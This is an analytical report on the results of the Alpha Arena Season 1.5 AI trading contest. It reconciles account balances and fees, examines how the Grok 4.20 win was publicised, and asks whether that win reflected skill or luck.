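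The returns also depend on the starting date. Grok 4.20's New Baseline account stood at $11,220 on 3 December, up 12.2% in three weeks from the original $10,000, but up 7.8% from its balance on 19 November, when the two-week official season began. A week after the official finish, the account had fallen to $10,314, reducing the profit on the original $10,000 to $314.

The prediction market's rules gave no closing date and referred only to the leaderboard at the end of the competition. The trade records suggest that Nof1 closed the accounts on 12 December. At 10:53 that day, DeepSeek's New Baseline account sold $28,040 of XYZ100, and 76 seconds later Grok 4.20's account sold $41,360 of the Microsoft contract. Lu interprets DeepSeek's sale as an attempt to avoid a coming fall in the index and considers whether Grok's was luck or planning. Nof1 was more likely closing the accounts, since the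 two sales came so close together on the last day of trading.

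## November and December 2025: how the 32 accounts ended

Only six of the 32 accounts in Season 1.5 ended in profit, and together the accounts lost about a third of their money, according to ThinkAdvisor. On $320,000, that is a loss of roughly $107,000. Four of the six profitable accounts belonged to Grok 4.20, and the other two were among the 28 accounts run by the other seven models.

In the first season, two of six accounts made money and the accounts' combined value fell by 28%. The stock season was slightly worse on both counts, although the models now had news and some memory of earlier decisions. The extra information clearly did not make most of the models profitable, but because the markets were different, the results do not show that it did harm.

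### The final table

Two sources together give figures for 17 of the accounts. Lu copied total profits and losses from exchange records for seven models in New Baseline and Monk Mode. Smith's article on the news site Aigazine lists the top of the last leaderboard, including all six accounts that made money. Neither source is strong on its own. Lu's weekly table for one DeepSeek account contains figures that belong to another, and an Aigazine headline turned Grok's 12.11% return into 1,211%. But seven accounts appear in both sources, and their returns all match once Lu's dollar amounts are converted to percentages.

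| Model | New Baseline | Monk Mode | Situational Awareness | Max Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +0.48% | +3.66% | +34.59% | +1.93% |
| GPT-5.1 | −19.59% | −12.52% | loss | +8.88% |
| Qwen3-Max | −41.37% | −6.79% | loss | loss |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −50.53% | +7.30% | loss | loss |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −54.25% | −19.15% | loss | loss |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −57.65% | −10.45% | loss | loss |
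| Gemini 3 Pro | −64.94% | −10.94% | loss | loss |
| Grok 4 | loss | loss | loss | loss |

"Loss" in the table means that neither source gives a figure for that account. These accounts cannot have made money, because the table already lists all six that did.

The 17 accounts with figures lost 17% between them. If the whole field lost a third, the 15 without figures must have lost about half their money. Thirteen of those 15 were in Situational Awareness or Max Leverage, so most of the models probably lost heavily in these two contests.

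Another article by Smith helps to fill some of the gaps. It gives the average balance of five models about eight days after the official finish:

| Model | Average of four accounts |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | $11,139 |
| GPT-5.1 | $8,912 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | $6,382 |
| Qwen3-Max | $5,953 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $5,940 |

These averages and the known balances imply that GPT-5.1 had about $8,000 left in Situational Awareness. They also imply that the two missing accounts for each of the other models averaged about $6,200 for Kimi, $4,300 for Qwen and $4,000 for DeepSeek. These estimates are rough, because the averages seem to date from a day or so before the final balances and some accounts moved by hundreds of dollars a day, but they fit the conclusion that the missing accounts lost about half their money.

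Grok led the other models by a wide margin, but 85% of its profit came from one account. Its Situational Awareness account earned $3,459 of the $4,066 that its four accounts made in total. The other three gained 2% on average, which was still far better than the other models' accounts, nearly all of which lost money.

### Balances on 3 December and 12 December

Grok 4.20's returns in the final table average 10.2%. Caixin Global's *Trading by algorithm* (2025) gives its best-known result, 12.11%, as the return at the official finish on 3 December. (It converts this to about $12,200, but a 12.11% gain would bring $10,000 to $11,211.) The final table shows the accounts later, probably when Nof1 closed them on 12 December.

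Lu's figures show that the totals date from after the official finish. Lu describes Grok's New Baseline profit of $47.58 as the result of 15 days of trading, but Lu's weekly table puts that account at $11,220 on 3 December. The account lost nearly all of its remaining profit in the nine days after the season officially ended. Sina prints the 34.59% return in Situational Awareness beside the 12.11% average without mentioning that the two figures are from different dates.

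The choice of date affects several common statements about the result, including that Grok was the only entrant to make a profit. Caixin Global reports that the other models it names all finished 3 December with a loss, and that the worst had lost more than half its capital. This holds for the models' averages but not for every account. DeepSeek's Monk Mode account stood at $11,890 that day, a gain of 18.9%, and fell to $10,730 by the end.

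Smith also stresses that Grok made money in all four contests. It did so by 12 December, but on 3 December its Monk Mode account was at $9,946. Its Max Leverage account was probably in loss as well. Dudov, also writing for Aigazine, gives $14,673 for the Situational Awareness account at the official finish. An average return of 12.11% means that the four accounts held $44,844 in total, and subtracting the other three leaves

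$44,844 − $14,673 − $11,220 − $9,946 = $9,005

for Max Leverage. This estimate depends on Dudov's figure and assumes that all the balances come from about the same hour. If it is roughly right, two of Grok's four accounts were below $10,000 when it officially won.

Grok's average then rose sharply and fell again. An AI-generated timeline on Caixin Global's website puts its cumulative return at 26.75% on 8 December. By 11 December the average had fallen to $11,139, an overall gain of 11.4%. Smith writes that the model "kept climbing" after the season, but the 11 December balance was slightly below the one on 3 December.

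The Situational Awareness account moved even more. Two Aigazine articles carry undated leaderboards, which put it at $16,171 (Voloskovets) and $16,968 (Ullah). The higher figure would fit 8 December, since it leaves an average of about $11,240 for Grok's other three accounts. From $16,968 the account fell by a fifth to its final $13,459, losing half its profit. Voloskovets's leaderboard also shows a Gemini account in profit, at $10,503, but no Gemini account ended in profit. The count of six profitable accounts therefore also describes a single day.

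Grok's first place was more stable than its return. ForkLog reported that Gemini led on the first day with an average profit of more than $500, but Grok was ahead on 3 December and at the end. On the last averages, the nearest rival with reported figures was GPT-5.1, with a loss of 11%. If the contest had stopped on any recorded date from 3 December onwards, Grok would probably still have won, but by a different margin.

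### Fees and losing positions

ThinkAdvisor names excessive trading as one of the models' main faults. The fees that Lu recorded make it possible to estimate how much of each loss this explains. Lu's profits and losses match the changes in the account balances, so they are already net of fees, and adding the fees back gives the result of the positions themselves:

result before fees = final result + fees paid

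Gemini lost $6,494 in New Baseline, of which $1,876 (29%) was fees and $4,618 was losses on its positions. The table shows the same breakdown for the other models and for Monk Mode.

| Model | New Baseline: fees | New Baseline: before fees | Monk Mode: fees | Monk Mode: before fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | $966 | +$1,014 | $298 | +$664 |
| GPT-5.1 | $907 | −$1,053 | $529 | −$723 |
| Qwen3-Max | $1,299 | −$2,838 | $582 | −$97 |
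| DeepSeek V3.1 | $1,305 | −$3,748 | $1,923 | +$2,652 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $2,086 | −$3,339 | $364 | −$1,552 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | $2,114 | −$3,652 | $1,830 | +$786 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $1,876 | −$4,618 | $1,067 | −$27 |

In New Baseline, fees made up a third of the six losing models' combined loss. The share ranged from 26% for DeepSeek to 46% for GPT-5.1. The rest came mainly from bad positions, but it also includes funding payments and the spread between buying and selling prices, so trading cost more than the fees alone. These shares are approximate because each fee left a model with less money for its next position.

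These fees were large for accounts of $10,000. At the illustrative rate of 0.05% per order, Kimi's $2,114 in fees would correspond to orders worth $4.2 million, more than 400 times the money it started with. But all six losing models would have lost money even without fees. Bad timing and wrong position sizes, Azhang's other complaints about the models, therefore explain more of the losses than the number of trades does.

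Grok was the only one of the seven whose New Baseline positions made money before fees. They earned about 10% of the starting balance, and fees took 95% of that profit.

A falling stock market does not explain the losses either. The S&P 500 index of large American companies opened at 6,862 on 12 November, fell 3.3% in the first week, and then recovered to open at 6,842 on 10 December. DeepSeek's New Baseline account was slightly ahead after that first week and lost 18% in the next, when the index rose 2.8%. The index is only a rough guide to the seven contracts that the models could trade, but DeepSeek evidently lost money because of which positions it took and when.

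The models that borrowed most did not get the worst results. Gemini lost the most in New Baseline, where its average leverage was 8.4, the second lowest of the seven. Grok's was 9.1, the third highest. Azhang told ThinkAdvisor that Qwen was comfortable taking risks with high leverage, but Qwen's average was only 8.6 in New Baseline and 7.1 in Monk Mode. It may have behaved differently in the other two contests. Average leverage also doesn't show how large each position was or how long a model held it, which matter at least as much for the final balance.

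### Grok's 158 trades and Qwen's 1,418

The largest known difference in trading activity was in Situational Awareness, the contest Grok won by the widest margin. Over two weeks, Grok made 158 trades, about 11 a day, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt, about 100 a day.

Qwen had won the first season with 43 trades in 17 days, so the model did not always trade frequently. Sina concludes that a change of assets and market conditions can reverse a model's behaviour, and that no general-purpose model suits every market. But the prompt and the data had also changed, so the market may not have been the cause.

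Sina also cautions that the contest does not show why Grok held back. Grok could see its rivals' balances and its own rank, so it may have traded less because it was ahead. It may equally have found few attractive trades in that market. Counting its trades in New Baseline, where it saw no ranking, would help separate these explanations.

Trade counts are also a poor measure of fees, because one order may count as many trades and fees depend on the total value of the orders. Qwen paid only a third more in fees than Grok in New Baseline and about twice as much in Monk Mode. If the gap was similar in Situational Awareness, most of Qwen's 1,418 trades must have been small.

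Light trading was not enough to produce a profit. GPT-5.1 paid less in fees than Grok in New Baseline and lost a fifth of its account. Claude paid $364 in fees in Monk Mode, little more than Grok's $298, and had the largest loss of the seven models.

### What the Monk Mode instructions changed

The seven models with recorded figures lost an average of about $4,110 in New Baseline and about $700 in Monk Mode. All seven did better in Monk Mode, where the prompt stressed caution and preserving capital. The difference was $5,783 for DeepSeek, $5,400 for Gemini and $4,721 for Kimi, but only $319 for Grok.

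Lower fees account for only about a sixth of this improvement. The seven accounts in Monk Mode finished a combined $23,898 better off than those in New Baseline, and $3,960 of that came from lower fees. The rest came from their positions. Before fees, the New Baseline positions lost $18,234, while the Monk Mode positions made $1,704, a gain that fees turned into an overall loss.

Trading less, without trading better, would not have had this effect. Total fees were 38% lower in Monk Mode, which suggests that the models traded about 38% less by value. Before fees, they would have lost about $11,400 if their positions had lost money at the same rate per dollar traded, but they made a small profit. The compulsory stop-losses may have limited some losses, and the risk thresholds may have kept the models out of their worst trades. Luck may also have contributed, since seven accounts over one month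 are a small sample.

The individual models' results are also evidence against a simple link between trading less and losing less. DeepSeek paid 47% more in fees in Monk Mode and used the same average leverage of 9.4, yet it improved more than any other model. Lu suggests that prices kept crossing the thresholds in the prompt and set off repeated trades, which could explain the fees but not the profit. Claude reduced its fees the most, by 83%, and still lost 19%.

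The consistency of the seven results is better evidence for the prompt's effect than any single comparison. If the instructions had made no difference, each model would have had an even chance of doing better in Monk Mode, and the chance that all seven would do so is

(1/2)⁷ = 1/128, or about 0.8%

if their results were independent. They were not, because the models traded the same seven contracts over the same weeks and could easily have made similar mistakes. The true probability is therefore higher. Some of the gaps, such as Grok's 3.2 percentage points and GPT-5.1's 7.1, are also small enough to be chance.

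The comparison also depends on the closing date. On 3 December, Grok's New Baseline account was $1,274 ahead of its Monk Mode account, and it fell behind only in the following week. DeepSeek's Monk Mode account was already $4,000 ahead of its New Baseline account at the official finish, but more than half of the New Baseline account's eventual loss came afterwards, when it fell from $7,890 to $4,947. For both models, Monk Mode therefore looks better over the full period from 12 November to 12 December than over the official season.

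A large effect is still plausible. Sina reports that even slight changes to a prompt can greatly change how often a model trades, how big its positions are and whether it tends to go long or short. On balance, the evidence supports the claim that the Monk Mode instructions reduced losses for most of the models.

Five of the seven models still lost money in Monk Mode, despite its instructions to be cautious. A model that literally followed the advice to do nothing would have kept its $10,000 and finished third, behind DeepSeek and Grok 4.20. GPT-5.1 did best in Max Leverage, which gave the opposite kind of instruction.

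## December 2025 to February 2026: the mystery model is named and the win publicised

### Who named the model

Users of X guessed that the mystery model was xAI's Grok 4.20 before Elon Musk had said anything, according to Gizbot's *After Murmurs Around ChatGPT 5.2, Elon Musk Confirms Grok 4.20's Launch Timeline*. Çelebi (2025), in *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.20 release in 3-4 weeks*, dates their screenshots to the first week of December, when the official season ended. Neither article explains what the guess was based on.

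On 7 December Musk posted, "Grok 4.20 is coming out in 3 or 4 weeks." Some outlets connected this to the trading result, but the text of the post doesn't mention Alpha Arena, though it linked to another post that may have made the connection clearer. The next day Nigam (2025), in *Elon Musk confirms Grok 4.20 AI model coming in weeks*, still wrote of a model "presumed to be Grok 4.20" and relied on users' posts for the model's results.

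Some early coverage confused the entrants. Voloskovets described an "experimental build" of Grok 4.20 that had made around $3,000, and treated a mystery model with a gain of more than 30% as one of its rivals. A $3,000 profit on a $10,000 account is a 30% gain, so these were probably the same account. Dudov listed "several other mystery models" among those Grok had beaten, although the season had only one mystery model, which had four accounts.

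Nof1 is the best authority for the name because it ran the accounts and had to know which model it was calling. Bazir reports that Nof1's final leaderboard lists the winner as Grok-4.20, and Lu accessed the model's trading records under that name through links on Nof1's website. Musk later welcomed the win in public. The identification is therefore secure, although the December reports by Çelebi, Gizbot and Nigam quote no statement from Nof1 or xAI identifying the model.

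### The posts of 15 January

The story reached most people on 15 January 2026, about five weeks after the accounts stopped trading. An X account called X Freeze posted that Grok 4.20 had "just dominated" Season 1.5 and attached a screenshot of the leaderboard. Musk shared the post the same day and joked, "Ok, I think I see a way to pay for all those GPUs." The next morning the financial news site Benzinga published Gairola's report, which presented the result as an early success in making money from AI. Its figures came from X Freeze and, according to a note at the end, it was produced with the help of AI tools.

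Grok's four accounts had made a combined $4,066, trading with money that Nof1 supplied. xAI trained Grok 4 on its Colossus cluster, which has about 200,000 GPUs according to *xAI* (Zou, 2026).

xAI also could not simply have repeated the exercise with more money. A $1 million account at 9 times leverage would hold $9 million of contracts, but Blockworks Research had counted less than $8 million of trading in the Nasdaq contract over one full Sunday that October. Orders of that size would have moved the price against the buyer and reduced the percentage return.

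### Which of the claims hold

X Freeze wrote that Grok was "the only one to gain profits", and Gairola repeated this. Grok was the only model with an average profit across its accounts, but GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek each had one profitable account. The leaderboard alone was enough to show that other models had profitable accounts. Smith reports that Grok's accounts finished first, fourth, fifth and sixth, so if the sixth-placed account made money, the other models' accounts in second and third must have too.

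Those places also confirm the claim that Grok took four of the top six. In an earlier snapshot, Voloskovets listed Grok first, fourth, fifth and seventh, so the count also depended on the day. A high rank required very little profit because nearly all the other accounts had lost money. Grok's New Baseline account came sixth out of 32 with a gain of $48, and an account that never traded would have ranked just below it.

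Grok finished first in New Baseline and Situational Awareness, and second in the other two contests, behind DeepSeek in Monk Mode and GPT-5.1 in Max Leverage. "Dominated" is therefore too strong a word for its results in the individual contests. It had the best average because it avoided large losses in all four and made one large gain.

Nof1 set the four contests and every model had to enter all of them, but Smith wrote of strategies that Grok had "deployed", and Gairola thought the four results suggested that its success was not limited to one trading strategy. Dudov wrongly wrote that Grok competed in Situational Awareness while its rivals ran Monk Mode or Max Leverage. The coverage also called the four accounts "Grok variants", which could suggest that xAI's models in general had done well, but xAI's other entrant, Grok 4, lost money in all four contests. Gairola does not mention Grok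 4.

The phrase "live stock trading" is only partly accurate. The models traded with real money in live markets, but they traded perpetual futures and never owned shares. The December articles by Çelebi, Gizbot and Nigam wrongly called Alpha Arena a simulation, and Gizbot and Nigam also wrote that the models had a "virtual" $10,000.

X Freeze's claim that Grok is "making real money in live markets" was out of date by January, because the accounts had probably been closed since 12 December. Grok had made a few thousand dollars.

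### Reconciling the figures

Reports of the win give returns from about 10% to about 70%, mostly because they mix two measures and several dates. One measure is the average return of Grok's four accounts, and the other is the return of its best account, in Situational Awareness. X Freeze's figure of roughly $11,060 "from a $10,000 start" is close to the average of the four final balances, about $11,017 (a gain of 10.2%), though it reads like the balance of a single account. The $43 difference may only be due to a screenshot taken at a slightly different time. The "10%–12%" in the same coverage probably combines this result with the 12.11% from the official close. ChainCatcher's *Musk* also gives a best return of 47%, which matches Dudov's $14,673 for the Situational Awareness account.

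| Figure | What it measures | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.11%, or $11,211 | average of four accounts | 3 December | Smith |
| $14,673, or 46.7% | Situational Awareness | 3 December | Dudov |
| $16,171 | Situational Awareness | undated | Voloskovets |
| $16,968 | Situational Awareness | undated, perhaps 8 December | Ullah |
| $11,139 | average of four accounts | about 11 December | Smith |
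| $13,459, or 34.59% | Situational Awareness | final, probably 12 December | Smith |
| $11,060 | average of four accounts | undated, posted 15 January | Gairola |

Bazir's article said Grok's performance "skyrocketed" from roughly 12% to nearly 35% in ten days, but it compared the four-account average on 3 December with the best account's result at the end. Both measures fell over those days, the best account from 46.7% to 34.59% and the average from 12.11% to 10.2%.

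The 47% gain also supports the estimate that the Max Leverage account held about $9,005 on 3 December, which would mean that two of Grok's four accounts were below $10,000 when it officially won. By the same arithmetic, Max Leverage and Situational Awareness, the best account, held $23,678 together that day. If Max Leverage had held at least $10,000, Situational Awareness could have held no more than $13,678, a gain of 37%, but Dudov and ChainCatcher both put its gain about ten percentage points higher. This is still an inference, because no source gives the Max Leverage balance for that day, and Dudov and ChainCatcher may have used the same leaderboard.

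### The version that traded and the version xAI released

Musk's forecast of 7 December implied a release between 28 December and 4 January. ChainCatcher reports another forecast that the release was about three weeks away, with Grok 5 to follow some months later. Zou's history of xAI's models, updated on 22 January, lists Grok 4.1 and a voice product launched in December but not Grok 4.20. xAI opened a public beta in February, at least four weeks later than Musk first predicted. When the story spread in January, the public could not yet use the winning model, and independent researchers could not rerun it on the same task.

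xAI had disclosed almost nothing about it. Çelebi noted in December that the company had given no details of the architecture or training data. The same article nevertheless credited Grok 4.20 with superior reasoning and faster processing of real-world data, and Nigam expected major upgrades in financial analysis. Both were reading these qualities off the trading result, so their descriptions of the model are not separate evidence that it traded well for those reasons.

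According to Mordi, another Aigazine writer, the beta was a system of four cooperating agents. Grok coordinated the work, Harper did research and looked up current facts, Benjamin handled logic and code, and Lucas did creative work. They ran in parallel and checked one another's answers. xAI planned to update the system every week with what it learned from users, and Musk predicted that by the end of the beta in mid-March it would be "an order of magnitude smarter and faster" than Grok 4. Mordi cites the 12.11% return as an early result for this system, but an earlier version had earned it, and xAI had not said whether that version used several agents.

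By spring 2026, the name Grok 4.20 covered several products. Cloudflare's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* lists the multi-agent system as a separate model, with an identifier ending in 0309, probably for 9 March. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists reasoning and non-reasoning versions and dates the reasoning version to 14 April 2026. Any of these may trade differently from the model Nof1 tested.

The trading records are unlikely to show whether the mystery model was a single model or a multi-agent system. In Cloudflare's example, a user sends the multi-agent model one prompt, as with an ordinary model, so either kind could have worked with Nof1's harness in much the same way. The difference could still have affected the results, because several agents that check one another might reject a bad trade that a single model would make, and an agent that looks up current facts could find news that was not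 in the prompt. Zou describes search tools of this kind for Grok 4.1 Fast, which xAI released in November 2025. They run on xAI's servers, and the model decides when to search X or the web. If the mystery model had such tools switched on, it could have had information that other entrants lacked, even if they all received the same prompts. There is no evidence that it did, and Sina's report that all entrants received the same data counts against it.

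In July 2026 xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, released a newer model, Grok 4.5, as a tool for coding and agentic work, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

### Entering without a name

Testing an unreleased model anonymously lets the developer see how it performs outside the laboratory without announcing a product, and lets observers judge it without knowing who made it. xAI had done something similar before. Zou writes that Grok 4 Fast, released in September 2025, ranked first for search on LMArena during private evaluation. LMArena is a website that ranks chatbots by asking people to choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Other developers also test models anonymously, and in 2026 *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* described another unidentified model that had impressed its testers.

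The drawback is that a developer may be able to choose which results to put its name to. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined this problem on LMArena, where some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. They found Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Even if all the versions are equally good, their measured scores differ by chance, and the highest one overstates their quality. With independent, normally distributed errors, the best of two scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true value, the best of ten is 1.54 above, and the best of 27 is about 2 above.

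Alpha Arena left much less room for this because Season 1.5 had only one mystery model, and anybody could follow all four of its accounts while they traded. xAI could not have withdrawn a bad result from the leaderboard. Some later coverage was still selective, leading with the best of the four accounts, which returned 34.59%, more than three times Grok's average.

The anonymity could still have mattered, because a developer can claim an unnamed model's win afterwards, while a loss harms nobody's reputation unless someone identifies the model. Suppose many unnamed models trade without any skill, and their returns are normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 20%. If developers name only the models that make a profit, the named models will show an average gain of about 16%. Readers who see only those results would conclude that AI models trade well.

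There is no evidence that xAI would have concealed a loss, and it is unclear whether xAI or Nof1 decided when to reveal the name, which X users had already guessed. But anonymous entry makes it possible to publicise a win and conceal a loss, regardless of anyone's intentions. An organiser can prevent this by promising before the first trade to name every entrant on a fixed date, whatever the result.

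## Skill, luck and leverage in Grok's result

Grok 4.20 made money on average, while the 32 accounts together lost about a third of their money. All four of Grok's accounts finished above $10,000, and in Situational Awareness it made 158 trades while Qwen made 1,418. People have taken each of these facts as a sign of skill.

The trade count is the weakest of them. An account that trades less pays less in fees whether or not it picks stocks well. Grok also didn't consistently trade rarely. Between 3 and 12 December, Lu counted about 1,005 trades in its Monk Mode account and about 200 in New Baseline, though these counts are rough.

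The four gains are better evidence, although three of them were small, at 3.66%, 1.93% and 0.48%. At 9 times leverage, a price move of 0.41% in the wrong direction would have wiped out the largest of these three. If four unskilled accounts each had an even chance of making a profit, and their results were independent, all four would profit one time in 16. Grok's accounts were hardly independent, since the same model was trading the same few stocks in the same weeks. If the results were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between accounts, the chance would rise to one in five.

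A 50% chance of profit is too high an assumption for Season 1.5, in which only six of the 32 accounts made money. At that rate, four independent accounts would all make money about once in 800 attempts. The strength of the four gains as evidence of skill therefore depends on how much luck the accounts shared.

### How much an unskilled trader could gain

Most of Grok's profit came from its Situational Awareness account, which was up 46.7% at the official finish on 3 December. To see whether luck could produce such a gain, imagine a trader who cannot predict prices at all. Every day it bets on the index with 9 times its starting money, going long or short at random. The index typically moves 1% a day, each day's result is independent of the others, and the trader pays no fees and never suffers a liquidation. Over ten trading days, the standard deviation of its return is

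leverage × daily volatility × √days = 9 × 1% × √10 ≈ 28%

If eight such unskilled traders compete, the winner gains about 40% before fees on average, because the best of eight independent, normally distributed results is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that at least one of the eight reaches 46.7% is about 34%. Grok's account was also the best of all 32, and the best of 32 unskilled traders would gain about 59% on average.

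Moves of 1% a day fit the market of those weeks. S&P Global (2025) reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.5% between 12 and 20 November, and about 1.5 points of that came on the last day. The index then rose in each of the next five sessions, gaining roughly 4.7% in total by the 28 November close listed in WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 11/28/2025* (2025).

Ten days is an approximation of the contest's length. The official season had nine stock market sessions because of Thanksgiving, but the accounts seem to have started from $10,000 on 12 November, which would make fourteen sessions. Over fourteen sessions, the average winner gains 48%, almost exactly what Grok's account had made.

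The other assumptions matter more. If the eight traders' results have a correlation of 0.5, because they hold many of the same stocks, the average winner gains about 29% instead of 40%. The seven models with known fees paid between 9% and 21% of their starting money in New Baseline. If fees cost every trader 15%, the chance that one of eight independent traders reaches 46.7% drops from 34% to 11%. But the models could bet on single stocks, which move more than an index, and with a daily volatility of 1.5% the chance is 46% even after those fees. None of these figures is low enough to rule out luck, and Ross's random trading in the first season also suggested that luck couldn't be ruled out.

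Statisticians call the inflation of a winner's score the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) defines it for AI leaderboards as the expected gap between the top model's measured score and its true score. The imaginary traders have a true score of zero, so all of the winner's 40% is winner's curse. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the paper estimates a winner's curse of only 0.9 percentage points for the two tied leaders. It is this small because each score is an average over many tasks.

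They test their correction by ranking the models on half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. Alpha Arena allows a rough version of this test because the accounts kept trading after Grok officially won. Over the next seven sessions, Grok's average balance fell 1.7%, from $11,211 to $11,017. Smith took the extra days as a sign that Grok had not just been lucky, but a small loss doesn't support that. It is also weak evidence against skill, since chance alone could easily move a four-account average by 12% to 19% in that time.

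### Grok's lead over the field

Grok's average is harder to put down to luck than its best account, because good and bad luck partly cancel out over four accounts. The final average was +10.2%, against about −33% for the field, which is a lead of 43.5 percentage points. Suppose that all eight entrants were equally able and that −33% was what any of them could expect. The standard deviation of a four-account average is then

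σ × √((1 + 3ρ) ÷ 4)

where σ is the standard deviation of one account and ρ is the correlation between accounts. With σ at 28%, this comes to 14% for independent accounts and 22.5% for a correlation of 0.5. Grok's lead is 3.1 standard deviations in the first case but only 1.9 in the second.

The table gives the chance that the luckiest of eight equal entrants would lead the field by at least as much as Grok did.

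| Standard deviation of one account | Independent accounts | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (observed spread in New Baseline) | below 0.1% | 7% |
| 28% (ten trading days at 9 times leverage) | 1% | 19% |
| 41% (21 trading days at 9 times leverage) | 13% | 53% |

The last row covers the same month as the final balances, 12 November to 12 December. But the seven recorded returns in New Baseline were closer together than that row suggests, with a standard deviation of 23%. This is partly because an account that has lost half its money can only make smaller bets. The observed spread is probably the better guide, and it favours Grok.

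The correlation of 0.5 is a guess. The weekly balances that Lu printed give a correlation between the New Baseline and Monk Mode accounts of 0.15 for Grok and 0.73 for DeepSeek. Each figure is based on only four weeks, so 0.5 is plausible but not established.

A check that doesn't require estimating volatility gives a similar answer. Grok finished first or second in all four contests. If eight entrants were equally good and their results were independent from one contest to the next, the chance that at least one of them would finish in the top two every time is about 3%. The chance would be higher if the same luck affected an entrant's results in more than one contest.

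It is therefore fairly likely that Grok traded better than most of its rivals. Doing so required little skill, because an account that never traded would have beaten 26 of the 32. Grok's lead over such an account was only 10.2 points. With σ at 28%, an unskilled trader paying no fees would average a gain at least that large over four accounts between a quarter and a third of the time, even before allowing for Grok being the best of eight. The results are fair evidence that Grok avoided the mistakes that ruined other accounts, but almost no evidence that it could predict prices.

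### Compared with holding the index

A trader can also make money without skill by holding stocks while the market rises. The S&P 500 closed at 6,850.92 on 12 November, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 11/12/2025* (2025), and at 6,642.16 on 19 November, according to WTOP's report for that day. Lu's index levels for those dates are within 0.2% of WTOP's. Lu puts the index at 6,856.7 on 3 December, up 3.3% from 19 November but almost unchanged from 12 November.

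The table shows what a long position with 9-times leverage would have returned before fees and funding. The Nasdaq contract prices come from Grok's and DeepSeek's trades.

| Period | Asset | Price move | Return at 9 times leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November to 3 December | S&P 500 | −0.1% | −1% |
| 19 November to 3 December | S&P 500 | +3.3% | +30% |
| 12 to 20 November | S&P 500 | −4.5% | −41% |
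| 19 to 20 November | S&P 500 | −1.5% | −14% |
| 21 November to 12 December | Nasdaq contract | +4.1% | +36% |

Someone who bought on 19 November and held would have made more than twice Grok's 12.11%, but buying a week earlier would have earned nothing. Only two of Grok's accounts have balances for 19 November. From then until 3 December, New Baseline gained 7.8% and Monk Mode lost 0.6%. After accounting for leverage, both trailed the index by a wide margin. Even at Monk Mode's average leverage of only 5.7, holding the index would have earned about 19%.

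The holder would also have had to avoid liquidation during the fall. At 9 times leverage, the exchange would probably have liquidated the position after a drop of 9% or 10%, judging by the margin it kept on Claude's bitcoin trade. The 4.5% fall to 20 November, measured at closing prices, would have cost the holder two fifths of the account but probably left the position open. The index may have gone lower during the day. At 20 times leverage, which Lu says was compulsory for the Nasdaq contract in Max Leverage, a fall of that size would have forced the position to close, and the trader would have missed the rebound.

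The S&P 500 is only a loose benchmark, because the models could not trade it and technology stocks did worse than the index. S&P Global reports that the index's technology sector lost 4.36% in November, the worst result of any sector. Nvidia lost more than 10%, so anyone who held it all month at 9 times leverage would have lost nearly everything. The Nasdaq contract is a closer benchmark, and a 9-times position in it from 21 November would have slightly beaten Grok's best account. But that date was close to the bottom of the market, which nobody could have known at the time.

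Grok does not seem to have made its money by holding the index, at least in New Baseline. That account gained 4.1% in the week when the index fell 3.3%, lost 8.5% in the week when it recovered, and gained 17.8% the week after, when the index rose only 0.5%. A constant 9-times long position in the index would have lost about 30% in the first of those weeks. Lu calculates a beta of −1.44, meaning that the account tended to fall by 1.44% when the index rose by 1%, and concludes that it generally moved against the market. Four weekly returns are too few to support this conclusion, because the standard error of the estimate is about 3.3 and the true beta could easily have been positive.

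### Why Grok did best where it saw its rivals' ranks

The Situational Awareness account finished 24 percentage points above Grok's average. That contest was the only one in which the models could see a ranking, so Grok may have used the ranking. Grok may also have taken bigger risks there and been lucky, or the account may have done best purely by chance.

Research on investment funds gives some reason to expect rank to affect risk-taking. Investors put much of their new money into the top-ranked funds, so a manager who is behind can gain a lot from a lucky jump and has little more to lose. Brown, Harlow and Starks, in *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), found that funds behind at mid-year increased their volatility in the second half more than funds that were ahead. But Busse, in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2001), found no such effect using daily instead of monthly returns.

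Ranking traders by return encourages those who are behind to take more risk and the leader to take less. Suppose a trader is 30 percentage points behind a leader who has stopped trading, and the trader's bets earn nothing on average. If the standard deviation of its remaining return is 10%, it has about a 0.1% chance of catching up. Tripling its risk raises that chance to about 16%.

Grok's 158 trades and Qwen's 1,418 would fit this pattern if Grok was ahead for most of the contest and Qwen was behind, but Grok's later balances do not fit it. In the snapshot Ullah described, the account was more than $4,000 ahead of any rival in any contest. A leader protecting its lead would have cut its positions, but the account then lost a fifth of its value. Grok was evidently still taking large risks, which is possible with few trades if the positions are large.

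It is also unclear whether a language model would respond to a ranking as a fund manager does. Grok would not attract investors' money by ranking well, so any incentive had to come from the prompt, and Lu's paraphrase is the only source for the claim that the goal was to finish first. *Humans Are More Diverse*, a 2026 study of simulated AI development races, found that frontier models adopted extreme policies, while people's behaviour varied more. The other seven models also saw the ranking, and all lost money. By the earlier estimate, GPT-5.1 lost about 20% in this contest, the same as in New Baseline, where it saw no ranking.

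Greater risk-taking would explain both Grok's large gain and its rivals' losses. If the ranking or the wording of the prompt led all eight models to bet more, their results would spread out, and the luckiest would finish far ahead. Comparing leverage and position sizes in Situational Awareness with those in New Baseline would test this. Lu left the contest out of the analysis as irrelevant to market performance, so there are no published leverage figures for the account that earned 85% of Grok's profit.

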